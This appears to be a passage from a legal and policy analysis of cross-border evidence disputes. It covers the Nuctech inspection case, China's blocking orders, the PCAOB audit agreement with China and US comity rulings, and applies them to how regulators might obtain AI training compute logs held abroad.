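He also noted that the subsidiaries had not shown that they had sought Chinese approval or suggested another lawful way to provide the information. The Chinese laws they cited penalize disclosure without approval, so a company that has never applied for it cannot easily claim that the EU is forcing it to break them. According to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068*, the Chinese government ultimately owns Nuctech's group, so few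 companies could be better placed to seek approval.

The most serious penalty they cited was up to seven years in prison for disclosing state secrets, but they had not shown that any of the mailboxes contained such secrets. The other penalties were mostly fines, which EU courts rarely treat as irreparable harm because a company can later recover the money.

Van der Woude held that the validity of the Commission's demands depends on EU law, not Chinese law. A breach of public international law could also have counted against the demands, but he found no evidence of one. In weighing the interests, he reasoned that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another state's rules to resist EU law. They may store their emails wherever they like, but this does not entitle them to withhold messages that employees use for their daily work in the EU.

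This was one judge's provisional ruling, and it expressly left the main case open. The application was also thin, because the subsidiaries stated three of their five arguments without developing them. Van der Woude called their argument about Chinese law "extremely laconic". A company with a written refusal from Beijing and technical evidence about who can log in would have a better chance of proving harm.

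### The appeal and what Nuctech handed over

The Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the order, Nuctech had not shown that Chinese fines would threaten its survival. The Vice-President accepted that suspending its business or revoking its licence would be more severe, but found no information showing that the damage would be serious and irreparable. On criminal penalties, Nuctech still had not shown that the emails contained state secrets or that it had taken the necessary steps to get approval.

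The appeal therefore failed for lack of urgency, and the Vice-President did not examine the other two conditions. The first order is the only authority for the reasoning on jurisdiction, which the Court of Justice has not endorsed.

ThePrint's *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection* quoted the company as accepting the decision with "disappointment but respect". The Commission resumed its inspection in Brussels on 3 April, thirteen days after the ruling. A year later, Nuctech told the General Court that it had handed over digital information to EU officials "under duress", although this risked breaking China's data security law (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). It is unclear whether Nuctech produced everything the Commission wanted, but the Commission obtained at least some of the disputed information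 before a final judgment.

On 11 December 2025 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation. In its notice, it cited indications that Nuctech had received grants, tax advantages and cheap loans since July 2018, which may have helped it underbid competitors for public contracts. It is not clear from the notice whether any of this evidence came from the mailboxes.

### The question before the court in April 2026

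The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026 in extended composition, with more judges than usual. The dispute had narrowed to 21 mailboxes that Nuctech had archived in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation, according to its lawyers in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026). The regulation lets inspectors demand information that is "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and the judges must decide whether the archives meet that test.

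"Accessible" has at least three possible readings. The narrowest would cover only files that an employee in Warsaw can open with an existing password. A broader reading would include files that the group's IT department could make available to that employee within minutes. The broadest would cover anything the subsidiary could obtain by asking its parent, which would include most of the group's records. Crofts reports that the judges asked Nuctech whether how it had organized its IT system might undermine enforcement, so they were at least aware that a company could set up its systems to keep files outside the narrowest reading.

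No General Court judgment was known as of early December 2026. The Commission reviewed the regulation in July 2026 and proposed no changes to its power to investigate on its own initiative. In a commentary on Mondaq, a Chinese law firm objects that the review cited the Nuctech case as evidence that the tool works well while the investigation was still open.

### China's orders of May and August 2026

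On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, the Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech improper. The ministry complained that the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. AsiaOne reported that the declaration was the first use of the April rules and that a Commission spokesperson called the requests "standard measures".

The order's text is narrower than the blanket ban on helping the EU's investigation that press reports often described. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), the ministry objects to the EU's "cross-border investigative actions against Chinese entities" and forbids anyone to implement or assist them. An engineer in Beijing who restores an archived mailbox for the Commission is assisting a cross-border measure, but a Nuctech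 employee who gives it a Polish sales contract from a filing cabinet in Warsaw is not obviously doing so. Geopolitechs likewise reads the ban as covering data in China and extending to lawyers, technicians and service providers.

The order gives Chinese companies some of the evidence that Nuctech lacked in 2024. A company can now point to a public prohibition, and a judge could hardly blame it for not applying for approval that the government has ruled out. But the order probably came too late to help Nuctech in its main case. Van der Woude noted that a court judges an inspection decision by the facts when the Commission adopted it, which was two years before the order. The order also doesn't change his view that EU law determines what the Commission may demand.

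China issued the second order on 19 August. It took effect immediately, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*. The Business Times' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe* reported that in May the Commission had opened an in-depth investigation into JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for Ceconomy, a German electronics retailer. The Ministry of Justice again objected to demands for information held in China, and Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) quoted a spokesperson threatening countermeasures if the EU continued.

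JD.com has more to lose from a deadlock than Nuctech did, because it needs the Commission's clearance to complete its purchase. Withholding information can delay the decision or turn it against the buyer. Geopolitechs describes how two Chinese bidders for European public contracts, the train maker CRRC and the solar company LONGi, withdrew after the Commission opened in-depth investigations. A model developer could likewise leave the European market instead of disclosing its logs, and it would then lose its European customers as a result of the order that protected its data.

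In both cases the Commission also approached companies it was not investigating. China's commerce ministry complained in May that the EU had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate in the Nuctech investigation. In August it said the EU had asked banks in China for extensive information unrelated to the JD.com case, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Banks know the terms of a company's loans, much as a cloud provider knows how many chips a developer used and for how long. The Commission could therefore ask a Chinese cloud provider with business in Europe about a developer's training run, even if the developer had no office in Europe.

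### Fines, daily penalties and the facts available

If a company still refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At these maximum rates, the daily penalties add up to more than the one-off fine after 73 days.

The Commission can also decide the case on the facts available, meaning that it uses the evidence it has and need not assume the missing evidence would favor the company. Geopolitechs traces this practice through older anti-subsidy cases under separate EU trade law. In a coated fine paper investigation around 2010 and 2011, Chinese banks withheld loan files, citing confidentiality. The Commission replaced the Chinese borrowing costs with higher outside rates, including those paid by lower-rated companies in Taiwan. It concluded that the paper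 makers had received large subsidies, and they challenged the decision in court and lost. In a 2017 steel case, the Commission treated loans as illegal subsidies after state-owned banks refused to provide their approval documents.

A regulator could treat missing training logs the same way by assuming 50% utilization. For the 35,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, that assumption affected only whether training crossed the American thresholds, but for a smaller cluster it could determine whether training crossed the European one. In 30 days of 16-bit training, 5,000 of the same chips would perform 6.5×10^24 operations at 20% utilization, which is below the European threshold, and 1.6×10^25 at 50%, which is above it. A developer that claimed the lower figure would need its logs to support it, and could no longer gain by keeping them in China.

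The AI Act has no express rule that lets the Commission decide on the facts available. However, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, using evidence such as the number of users and the model's capabilities. It can also fine a developer for failing to answer an information request.

An unfavorable estimate works better for subsidies than for safety. The Commission can still order a remedy that protects competitors if it overestimates a subsidy. But if it assumes a hidden training run was large, it can impose legal duties on the developer and still not know which model the run produced or whether there was a second run.

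### Broadcom and documents protected by US law

American companies have raised a similar objection. In February 2026 the Commission asked Broadcom and its subsidiary VMware for documents about their software licensing, including messages with in-house lawyers that are privileged under US law but not under EU law. The companies asked the General Court to suspend that part of the request. The court refused on 3 August, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

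The reasoning resembled that in the Nuctech order. The court held that the Commission can request documents from companies outside the EU when their conduct has an immediate and substantial effect on the EU market, and it rejected the argument that the Commission needed the other country's consent. It also found that the EU's cooperation agreements with the United States did not limit this power. Because the main elements of Broadcom's licensing strategy applied worldwide, documents with no particular link to Europe could still be relevant. Training logs could be relevant for the same reason when a developer sells the same model worldwide.

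Broadcom had less at stake than a company facing a Chinese ban. US privilege lets a client keep legal advice confidential, but the client is not normally punished for disclosing it. Broadcom feared losing that protection in the United States, and the court found that the companies had not shown that compelled disclosure would have this effect. The Commission had also made a concession by leaving out legal advice from outside lawyers, which the court treated as a sign that the Commission had considered comity, or respect for another state's interests. The order is evidence that the EU applies its approach to American companies too, but it does not show how a judge would treat a proven risk of prison abroad. Broadcom's main case is undecided.

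### Training logs in China and a developer in Europe

The parallel with Nuctech is closest for a Chinese developer that sells its models through a European subsidiary and keeps its logs in China. If engineers in the Paris office can open the training dashboard in Beijing, the developer will find it hard to argue that the logs are inaccessible from Europe. The reasoning in the 2024 order would favor the regulator, and the developer would have to show that it had at least asked for Chinese approval.

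Many subsidiaries have no such access. A sales office might have customer accounts and marketing plans but no password for the cluster. The logs also have a weaker connection with Europe than Nuctech's emails. Van der Woude relied partly on employees' use of those mailboxes for their daily work in the EU, whereas a job log from a cluster in Guizhou records work that nobody in Europe did. A developer could fairly argue that a ruling about a Warsaw employee's inbox has little bearing on such a log.

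How the Commission requests data may matter more than where the subsidiary is. Nuctech's case concerns an inspection, in which officials go to an office and demand the records it can access. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request compute records directly from the developer, even one in China. Broadcom is the closer precedent here, because it involved a written request to a foreign company and the court did not consider which records a European office could access.

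The Commission has a harder time enforcing its requests against a developer with no European entity. The effects test may give it jurisdiction, but the developer may have no European bank account from which to collect a fine. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation available for the AI Office. That documentation includes the compute figure but not necessarily the raw logs behind it. If the representative has never had the logs, the Commission can demand them from the developer and ultimately restrict the model's sale, but it cannot retrieve them itself.

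Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) predicts that the courts' final position will affect other fields in which EU authorities have similar powers, possibly including AI law. There is no publicly known Chinese order against the AI Office's August requests to Chinese firms, but the ministry does not have to publish its findings.

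## Audit papers of Chinese companies listed in the United States

American regulators spent more than a decade seeking access to audit working papers held in China, and the Chinese government granted it in 2022. Working papers are the files in which an accounting firm documents how it checked a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the firm's file, rather than redo the audit, and judge whether the accountants had enough evidence for their opinion. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on its agreement with China, the board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities had long obstructed its work.

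### Why China withheld the papers

Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, traces the obstruction to rules the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued in October 2009. A foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect an audit firm in mainland China. Even with approval, Chinese officials had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results. A 2013 memorandum allowed some exchange of documents for enforcement cases but did not settle the question of inspections. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one firm. The PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and redacted others, saying they contained sensitive information or state secrets.

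The concern had some basis, because an accountant who audits a state oil company may copy supply contracts or investment plans into the file. Lee finds it hard to say whether the papers of such companies indirectly reveal national strategy. *Cooperation and win-win results*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, claimed that many of the papers contained classified information. But when the CSRC explained the 2022 agreement to reporters, it said that working papers generally do not contain state secrets, private details or large amounts of user data. The kind of papers accountants wrote had not changed in the meantime, so the government's view of the secrecy risk evidently depended in part on whether it wanted an agreement.

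China did grant some requests. Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S* reports that the CSRC said in April 2020 that it had supplied papers on 14 listed companies. The PCAOB complained in December 2021 that Chinese authorities insisted on a cooperation agreement before giving access, then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing one or carrying it out in full.

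### The SEC's case against five accounting firms

The SEC wanted working papers for fraud investigations, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires foreign audit firms to produce them on request. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, and against a fifth firm, Dahua.

The judge's decision, *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (SEC, 2014), describes one of these investigations in detail. A seafood company in Fujian had paid $27 million for a business whose main asset was the know-how for an algae-based drink. That know-how had cost $8,600 five months earlier. The seafood company gave investigators all the documents they asked for except those it claimed were privileged, and did not cite Chinese law as an obstacle. Its auditor, Dahua, refused to hand over the working papers, which were in Shenzhen. A compute auditor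 could similarly find that a cloud provider withholds records even though the developer cooperates.

Dahua had asked the finance ministry and the CSRC, and both told it not to send papers directly to the SEC. It said it had also sought consent from the secrecy and archives bureaus. In October 2011, officials had summoned six accounting firms and warned them of penalties for unauthorized disclosure. Dahua could show that it had sought approval, which Nuctech's subsidiaries could not do in 2024.

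Administrative Law Judge Cameron Elliot nevertheless ruled against the firms in January 2014, finding that they had willfully refused to comply. He rejected their argument that a willful refusal requires bad faith (Skadden, 2014). He barred the four larger firms from practicing before the SEC for six months and censured Dahua, which had already dropped its US-listed clients.

The conflict was visible as early as 2006, when Dahua registered with the PCAOB and stated that it could not provide working papers directly. The board accepted the registration but told the firm that it had to follow American law. Dahua repeated its warning in annual reports, received no answer and concluded that the board had accepted its position. An AI regulator could avoid this by settling access to foreign logs before it approves an auditor or a model, while it can still withhold approval.

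After the hearing, the SEC began receiving audit papers through the CSRC, and the four larger firms settled in February 2015. Each paid $500,000 and agreed to follow set procedures for document requests over the next four years, according to the SEC (2015). If later productions fell short, the SEC could impose a partial six-month bar, begin a faster proceeding or revive the old one. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Sanctions Chinese Affiliates of “Big Four” Auditing Firms* (2015) notes that the judge's original bar would have forced companies to find other auditors for their Chinese operations. The settlement avoided this as long as the firms complied.

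The larger dispute remained unresolved. The SEC now had a procedure for requesting papers about particular companies, usually after it suspected fraud, but the PCAOB still could not choose files for routine inspection, and its inspection pilot failed the next year.

### A trading ban that punished the auditors' clients

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. Under the act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those firms, and it must ban trading in a company's shares after identifying it for three consecutive years. The act also requires companies to disclose government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards.

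In its case, the SEC had to prove that each firm had willfully refused a request. The new act required only a finding about the host state's position, and its penalty fell on companies that had no control over the papers but considerable reason to lobby their government. The PCAOB made its first determination in December 2021. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that the determination affected 15 audit firms, whose clients included more than 160 public companies with a combined value of about $1.5 trillion. Because 2021 counted as the first year, trading bans could begin in 2024.

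These companies had no equally good place to list their shares. American stock markets were worth $52.2 trillion in 2022, or 2.6 times those of mainland China and Hong Kong combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The Service concludes that the act probably prompted China to negotiate. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said that access was possible only because of the act. She had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her claim. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and the CSRC began helping with PCAOB document requests in April, four months before the two sides signed an agreement.

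Congress cut the period from three years to two at the end of 2022. The change came too late to explain the agreement of August 2022, although the Senate had passed a bill in June 2021 to do the same thing. The shorter period mainly makes it riskier for China to withdraw access again.

Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. Lee thinks this likely signaled that Beijing put the security of their data above the benefits of an American listing. The ban thus worked on companies whose papers China could tolerate showing, but some of the most sensitive companies put their papers out of the PCAOB's reach by delisting.

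### The protocol of August 2022

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. The SEC's question-and-answer document, *Statement of Protocol*, explains that two further agreements cover inspections and investigations. The parties did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and each side described the terms differently. The comparison below draws on accounts by the Congressional Research Service, Hogan Lovells, Davis Polk and Lee.

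| Term | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and files | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides communicate beforehand to plan the work |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Personal and other restricted data | Inspectors use a "view only" procedure but can retain data they need | Special procedures apply, and Chinese data laws govern transfers |
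| Testimony | Inspectors can question anyone involved in the audit directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Later use | The PCAOB can pass information to the SEC for any of its purposes, including enforcement | Oversight covers audit firms, not the listed companies |
| Place | Investigators can question witnesses in China | The PCAOB works from Hong Kong |

Some of these descriptions are easy to reconcile. A Chinese official can deliver a complete file or sit in on an interview without changing the evidence, though an accountant may speak less freely with the official in the room. The accounts of how files are chosen are harder to reconcile, because advance planning could give the audit firm time to tidy its papers or let officials steer inspectors away from a sensitive company.

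Hong Kong was a compromise on where to hold inspections, because American inspectors could work there without entering the mainland. The Congressional Research Service worried that this would keep the inspectors at a distance and let China control which papers left the mainland, since the Data Security Law also restricts transfers to Hong Kong. The arrangement suits audits because inspectors mostly need files and people, which can be brought to them, but inspectors who have to count chips would still need to visit the cluster.

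### Eight files in nine weeks

The PCAOB tested the agreement before deciding whether China still obstructed its work. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the results, more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual.

The inspectors chose KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm that the SEC's judge had tried to bar eight years earlier, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They first selected five audits, then added one at each firm where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. The PCAOB said neither Chinese authorities nor the firms influenced the selection, and that it told them of its choices only after the signing.

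The board deliberately picked types of files that China had previously withheld, including files on large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. The Congressional Research Service had reported in September that the first batch contained no companies managed by the central government, so the test may have left out the hardest cases. Inspectors read thousands of pages and asked for two transfers of documents, halfway through and at the end. China met both deadlines. The CSRC also arranged for witnesses to testify on the PCAOB's schedule. The CSRC said in a statement, reproduced in Futu's *A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission answers reporters*, that interviews took place with Chinese participation and that personal data received special handling.

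On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier determinations, so the companies no longer faced a ban in 2024. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. The board said it often finds similar problems when it first inspects a jurisdiction, and eight audits chosen partly for risk cannot represent the whole market. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on local auditors whom no outsider inspects.

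An inspector also cannot easily detect that a document was never added to the audit file. Davis Polk expected companies to decide which information was too sensitive to give their auditors, and Hogan Lovells warned that some restricted data might never reach the accounting firm. The PCAOB could therefore receive every page of the file without redactions and still see a record that the company had screened.

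### China's rules of 2023 and access since then

China revised its rules to match the new arrangement. The April 2022 draft dropped the requirement that Chinese officials lead inspections, as Davis Polk noted. The CSRC and three other agencies issued the final confidentiality and archives rules in February 2023, effective 31 March. Foreign regulators must use a cross-border cooperation mechanism, and an audit firm needs consent from the CSRC or another competent authority before it gives them documents. Working papers produced in the mainland must stay there unless the firm gets approval to send them abroad. A company also needs approval before it gives its auditor documents that contain state secrets or the work secrets of government bodies.

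The 2009 rules already provided for approvals, so the larger change was that China stopped insisting on running the inspections itself and began to grant approvals. The PCAOB had completed its first inspections months before the new rules took effect. The Data Security Law did not change, and Hogan Lovells reads the protocol as a channel through which companies can provide data in compliance with that law. China could open a similar channel for training records under Article 36 without amending the law.

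By May 2023 the PCAOB had begun that year's fieldwork and expected to have inspected firms with 99% of the relevant market by December, up from 40% in 2022. Those statements are too early to show whether China still gave full access in 2025 and 2026. The board can make a new determination at any time, and two consecutive years of obstruction would now be enough for a trading ban. The absence of a new determination would suggest that access continued, but would not show how complete the files were.

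### What an AI developer or host state would have to want

For an AI regulator, the closest equivalent to a trading ban is a ban on selling models whose training records it cannot check. This would matter most to developers with many foreign customers. A Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home could leave the foreign market, as the five state-owned companies left New York. A stock exchange can stop almost all trading in a share, but a sales ban would not stop foreign users from downloading and running a model whose weights have been published. The developers most willing to leave would probably include those with military or government customers, and a foreign regulator might most want to examine those developers' training runs.

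A sales ban may have little effect on the host state if the developer is foreign. If a Chinese company trained in Malaysia and Malaysian law blocked the audit, losing European customers would hurt the company but cost Malaysia little. Malaysia would have more reason to negotiate if the regulator refused to accept any model trained in a country that blocked audits, because developers with European customers would then have reason to rent chips elsewhere. This is closer to the American act, which made one government's position harmful to all the companies that depended on it. A host state may also accept audits in order to keep receiving advanced chips.

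A waiting period of two or three years would be too long for a single model. The example cluster of 35,000 chips could pass 10^26 operations in a month, and the developer might replace the resulting model before the ban began. The period is better suited to judging whether a country gives reliable access over many runs. For an individual run, the regulator would need to withhold approval until it had seen the records, and the operator would have to preserve them until then.

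### Why working papers are easier to screen than telemetry

Accountants write working papers for other accountants to read. The papers are sorted by client and year, and most of the sensitive material is in words or figures that an official can find and mark. A team can read thousands of pages in several weeks.

Telemetry is much larger than audit papers. If each of the 35,000 chips in the example recorded its utilization once a minute, the cluster would produce about 1.5 billion readings in 30 days. Software could easily remove names and account numbers, but the pattern of readings may itself be sensitive, because it can reveal when a government customer used the machines. An official can't redact that pattern without damaging the evidence. If the cluster ran at 50% utilization, withholding records for 12% of the month's work would bring the documented total just below the American threshold.

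The "view only" procedure would also need to change, because an inspector can understand a contract by reading it in a closed room but can verify very little by looking at a billion readings on a screen. The auditor would have to run its own software on the data in that room and take away the result, and the host state would want to check that the software copied nothing else.

The PCAOB's method could reduce the amount of data that has to leave the host state. An accounting firm there could examine the raw logs and record its tests, samples and calculations in working papers. The foreign regulator would inspect those papers and question the people who wrote them, perhaps in a third place such as Hong Kong. The papers would be small enough for host-state officials to screen much as they screen financial audits. The regulator would be trusting a local firm with the part of the work that is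 hardest to verify. Seven of the first eight audits that the PCAOB opened lacked sufficient evidence, so the regulator would need the right to choose some logs and repeat the calculations itself.

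## US courts and evidence that foreign law forbids sending

American courts can order a company to produce evidence from abroad even if a foreign law makes sending it an offence. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987). Three people sued two manufacturers owned by the French state after a French-built Rallye aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, injuring the pilot and a passenger. They asked for documents kept in France. The manufacturers objected that France's blocking statute made it a crime to comply unless the request came through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty that lets a court in one country ask another country to collect evidence for a civil case.

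The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not stop an American court from ordering production. The manufacturers had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States, so they had to accept the same legal burdens as their American competitors. The president of the EU General Court used similar reasoning against Nuctech in 2024.

A blocking statute still has some weight as evidence of a foreign state's interests, but the Supreme Court has said that it matters only so far as its terms and enforcement identify an interest in withholding "specific kinds of material". A very broad law is therefore weak evidence in an American court. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers every record stored in the mainland, so it gives a judge little reason to think that China has a particular interest in data on how much one cluster is used. A catalogue that classed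 maps of substations as important data would be better evidence.

Four of the nine justices partly dissented. Justice Harry Blackmun wanted litigants to try the treaty first in most cases and predicted that courts would otherwise seldom use it.

### The comity analysis applied to training records

When foreign law forbids disclosure, an American judge uses a comity analysis to decide whether to order it anyway. The Supreme Court listed five factors for this analysis, taken from a draft restatement of American foreign relations law. Many courts also consider the company's hardship and good faith, two factors that the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun traces to a later case, *Linde v. Arab Bank*. The last column of the table below applies each factor to a request for training records.

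| Factor | What favors production | A request for training records |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The case depends on the documents | Strong for job logs and utilization, weak for floor plans |
| Specificity | The request names particular records and dates | Strong for one cluster over one month, weak for "all records" of a data center |
| Origin | The information originated in the United States | Usually weak for an offshore run, stronger for job settings written at an American head office |
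| Alternatives | No other practical source exists | Weaker if the developer has its own copy or the host state would help |
| National interests | The American interest outweighs the foreign one | Strong for a suspected weapons program, much weaker for a late compute report |
| Hardship | Punishment abroad is unlikely or mild | Depends on the host state's record of enforcement |
| Good faith | The company hid or destroyed evidence, or never sought permission | Depends on whether it kept the logs and applied for approval |

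The Supreme Court left the weighing to trial judges but suggested that they consider how intrusive each request is. It contrasted a question about which pilots had flown the test flights with a demand for all the engineering drawings of one wing part. An authority could likewise start by asking only for the figures in the compute formula, because a judge would be more willing to compel those than the complete telemetry.

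### Cadence v. Syntronic and the 24 computers in Beijing

A company that relies on foreign law must first prove that the law forbids what the court has ordered. The defendants in *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, failed to prove this, so the judge never weighed the comity factors.

Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, sued the engineering group Syntronic in May 2021 for using its programs without a licence. The software automatically sends Cadence usage reports, which identified computers at Syntronic's Beijing subsidiary. In August, Cadence asked to inspect them. Syntronic said in sworn answers that it no longer had them, then admitted in March 2022 that it still had 24 but had reformatted them all. In April, Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero ordered Syntronic to send the machines to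 the United States within two weeks.

Syntronic had cited Chinese privacy law only vaguely until the day of the deadline, when it named Article 39 of the Personal Information Protection Law. That article requires a company to get a person's separate consent before sending that person's information abroad. Some employees who had used the computers refused consent, and Syntronic could not find others. It offered an inspection in China instead.

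Cadence replied that Article 13 of the same law lets companies handle personal information without consent for several reasons, including to fulfil legal obligations. Spero decided that this exception covered transfers abroad, because Article 13 refers generally to the law's other consent requirements and a commentary by experts who had helped draft the law supported applying it to exports. He also decided that an American court order counted as a legal obligation, because he found nothing in the text that limited legal obligations to Chinese ones. He therefore saw no conflict between his order and Chinese law.

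The second answer is more doubtful than the first. Neither side could cite a Chinese decision on the point, and Syntronic's expert thought it obvious that foreign court orders did not count as legal obligations under the exception. If they do, any foreign court can create the exception by issuing an order. Spero also noted that Syntronic had not pursued the argument that the transfer needed approval from the Chinese authorities. An operator asked for training logs would probably rely on the approval requirement in Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which has no exception for legal obligations. The judge would then find it harder to avoid the comity analysis.

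Even a proven conflict might not have helped Syntronic. Spero cited *Inventus Power v. Shenzhen Ace Battery*, a 2021 case in which an Illinois federal court ordered a company to produce evidence even though it found that Chinese law barred the company from doing so.

Syntronic missed a new deadline in July and appealed to the district judge, Susan Illston of the Northern District of California. On 12 September 2022, Illston rejected its objections and gave it one more week to ship the computers. She also ordered the parties to hire an independent company to isolate irrelevant personal information before Cadence examined the rest. Thirteen months after Cadence's request, the machines were still in China, and Syntronic's lawyers conceded that reformatting had "kind of wiped" data from at least some of them.

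An independent company could screen job logs in the same way. Lost data are a bigger problem. Cadence's own usage reports let it identify the computers, but they could not replace the data lost from the disks. A chip vendor's sales records would not replace deleted telemetry either.

### Three Chinese banks and a North Korean front company

The US government can also demand evidence, and courts may give its interests more weight than those of a private company. In December 2017 it subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records of a defunct Chinese company that it believed had laundered money for North Korea's nuclear weapons program. Judge David Tatel wrote in *In re Sealed Case* (2019) that the company had made more than $100 million in dollar payments in about three years. The government did not suspect the banks of wrongdoing.

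Chinese officials told the banks that they could release the records only through China's agreement with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas for records* (2019) explains that the Justice Department did not use the agreement because of China's past lack of cooperation. Zagaris (2019) reports that American officials had traveled to China in April and August 2018 to discuss its repeated failure to answer such requests. The legal note *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* describes many requests still outstanding in other cases.

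Chief Judge Beryl Howell accepted the US government's sworn accounts of a decade of unsatisfactory responses from China. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to her promising to "promptly review and process" a request in this case, but the US government never sent one. Her finding that a request would be futile therefore depended on China's record in other cases. An AI regulator could not easily make the same showing, because no host state is known to have refused a compute request. A regulator would be wise to send one before going to court and to record how long the host state takes to reply.

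The government conceded that the banks would break some Chinese laws if they complied, so Howell had to weigh the comity factors. The records' foreign origin and the banks' good faith counted against production. But the subpoenas named specific accounts and years, and the investigation depended on the records. Howell gave the most weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and she ordered the banks to comply in March 2019. The appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld her decision in July.

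Howell thought the risk of punishment in China was speculative and small. She found no case in which a state-owned Chinese company had suffered severely for obeying a foreign court, and she thought the Chinese government was unlikely to punish banks it largely owned. A private data center operator could not count on such lenience. It could also cite the fines in the Data Security Law and the powers in Decree 835, both of which came after her ruling. To show real hardship, it would still need evidence that the authorities use those powers against companies that obey foreign courts.

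### Cases in which secrecy prevailed

The banks relied on a 1987 case, also called *In re Sealed Case*, in which the same appeals court had overturned a contempt order. A bank owned by one foreign country had refused to give a grand jury the records of its branch in another country, where secrecy law forbade disclosure. The judges objected to forcing a foreign company to break a foreign country's law inside that country. They also noted that the bank was an innocent third party acting in good faith and that its manager could testify about many of the facts.

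Tatel acknowledged that the three Chinese banks resembled the earlier bank in most of these ways, and that their position was worse in one respect, since a Chinese bank cannot leave China as a bank could close a foreign branch. The court distinguished the earlier case mainly because it concerned ordinary law enforcement, whereas this one concerned nuclear weapons.

A routine compute audit looks more like the 1987 case. The cloud provider is often a third party not accused of wrongdoing, and the developer can testify about the run and produce its own training logs. An authority that invoked national security would have to explain what danger the run posed. Showing that the training run exceeded 10^26 operations would probably not be enough by itself, because many lawful models exceed that threshold.

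A court can also protect one class of document and order production of the rest. In *Wultz et al v. Bank of China Limited* (2013), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described how she had ordered the bank to produce records despite Chinese bank secrecy law. Her order made one narrow exception, for confidential regulatory documents. A data center's closest equivalent to those documents would be its correspondence with Chinese security regulators, such as an important-data risk report. An operator could withhold that report under a similar exception and still have to produce its utilization logs.

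### Contempt fines and adverse inference

After the three banks ignored her order, Howell held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day. She wrote in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, that smaller fines would hardly affect banks worth billions. Bank of China had faced the same daily fine in 2015, and a state-owned company from an unnamed country had faced it in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena*, although that company also argued that compliance would break its home country's law.

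At this rate, contempt fines exceed the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 after 20 days and reach about $18 million in a year. A large cloud provider might still prefer paying that to losing its licence in the host state. Howell reserved the right to raise the fines but suspended them during the banks' appeal, so at first the banks paid only legal fees for resisting. One bank had more at risk because it had no American branch and depended on accounts at American banks. Zagaris, who ranks it ninth in China by assets, notes that it could have lost access to US dollars.

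One bank argued that it had substantially complied because it had collected the records, preserved them and asked China for permission to release them. Howell replied that everyone is expected to preserve evidence. An operator therefore cannot avoid contempt merely by preserving its logs in the host state, but doing so would help it show good faith.

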